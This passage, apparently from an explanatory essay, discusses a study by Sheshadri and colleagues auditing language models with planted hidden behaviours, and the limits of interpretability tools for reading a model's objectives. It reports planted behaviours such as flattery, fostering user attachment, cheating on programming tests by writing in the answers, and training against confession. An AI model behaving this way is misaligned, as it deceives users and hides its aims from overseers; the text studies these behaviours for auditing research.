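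The scoring also makes the task easier than a real audit, because an auditor with one correct guess and nine wrong ones succeeds. A developer with the same ten guesses wouldn't know which to act on. Most of the planted traits are also behaviours, such as flattery or growing enthusiasm. One model's description says it "secretly wants" users to become attached to it, but researchers planted this by showing or describing how such a model behaves. An auditor who finds that behaviour still hasn't established the model's objective.

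### Looking inside the model

A network's internal activity consists of the numbers it computes between its input and its output. If researchers could read an objective from these numbers, they wouldn't need to rely on what the model says or does. Sheshadri and colleagues tested several tools for this. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks the activity into features that people can often interpret, such as one that responds to discussion of AI regulation. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to describe another model's activity in words. In *steering*, researchers add a pattern to the activity and observe how the output changes.

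These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They lowered the rate by between 3 and 4 points on models with the stronger training against confession.

In one of the easier models, the hidden behaviour was scepticism towards regulating AI. The auditor found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 by supplying the first words of the model's answers, which doesn't require access to internal activity.

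Finding a representation of something in a model doesn't show that the model has it as an objective. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a relevant clue, but the auditor asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A model that doesn't cheat might well have the same features when working on such problems. A network can also represent a goal in one part and act on something else in another. The CoinRun agent, for example, used different proxies for the coin to choose its actions and to estimate its reward.

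To show that a representation guides action, researchers have to change it and see whether the action changes as predicted, but such interventions can also mislead. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on them. A confession produced by steering may therefore be an effect of the steering rather than something the model was hiding.

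Even a successful intervention may identify only a means to what the agent wants. Suppose we suppressed the commercial shopkeeper's thought that regular customers count their coins, and he then began to cheat. We would know that the thought guided his behaviour, but he wants honest trade only for the money. To find out what he ultimately wants, we would still have to vary what honesty brings him, or what he believes it brings him. On Dennett's view, there is no fact about what he wants beyond the best interpretation of his behaviour, so his brain activity would only help us predict what he would do.

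A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues (2025) showing that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. An objective acquired gradually, from many kinds of training, could be spread more widely through the network, so these success rates may be too optimistic. They could also be too low for a stronger investigator, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best models of late 2026 and often used its tools poorly. In two thirds of the runs where it had a tool to make the investigated model continue raw text without help from a second AI model, it never used that tool.
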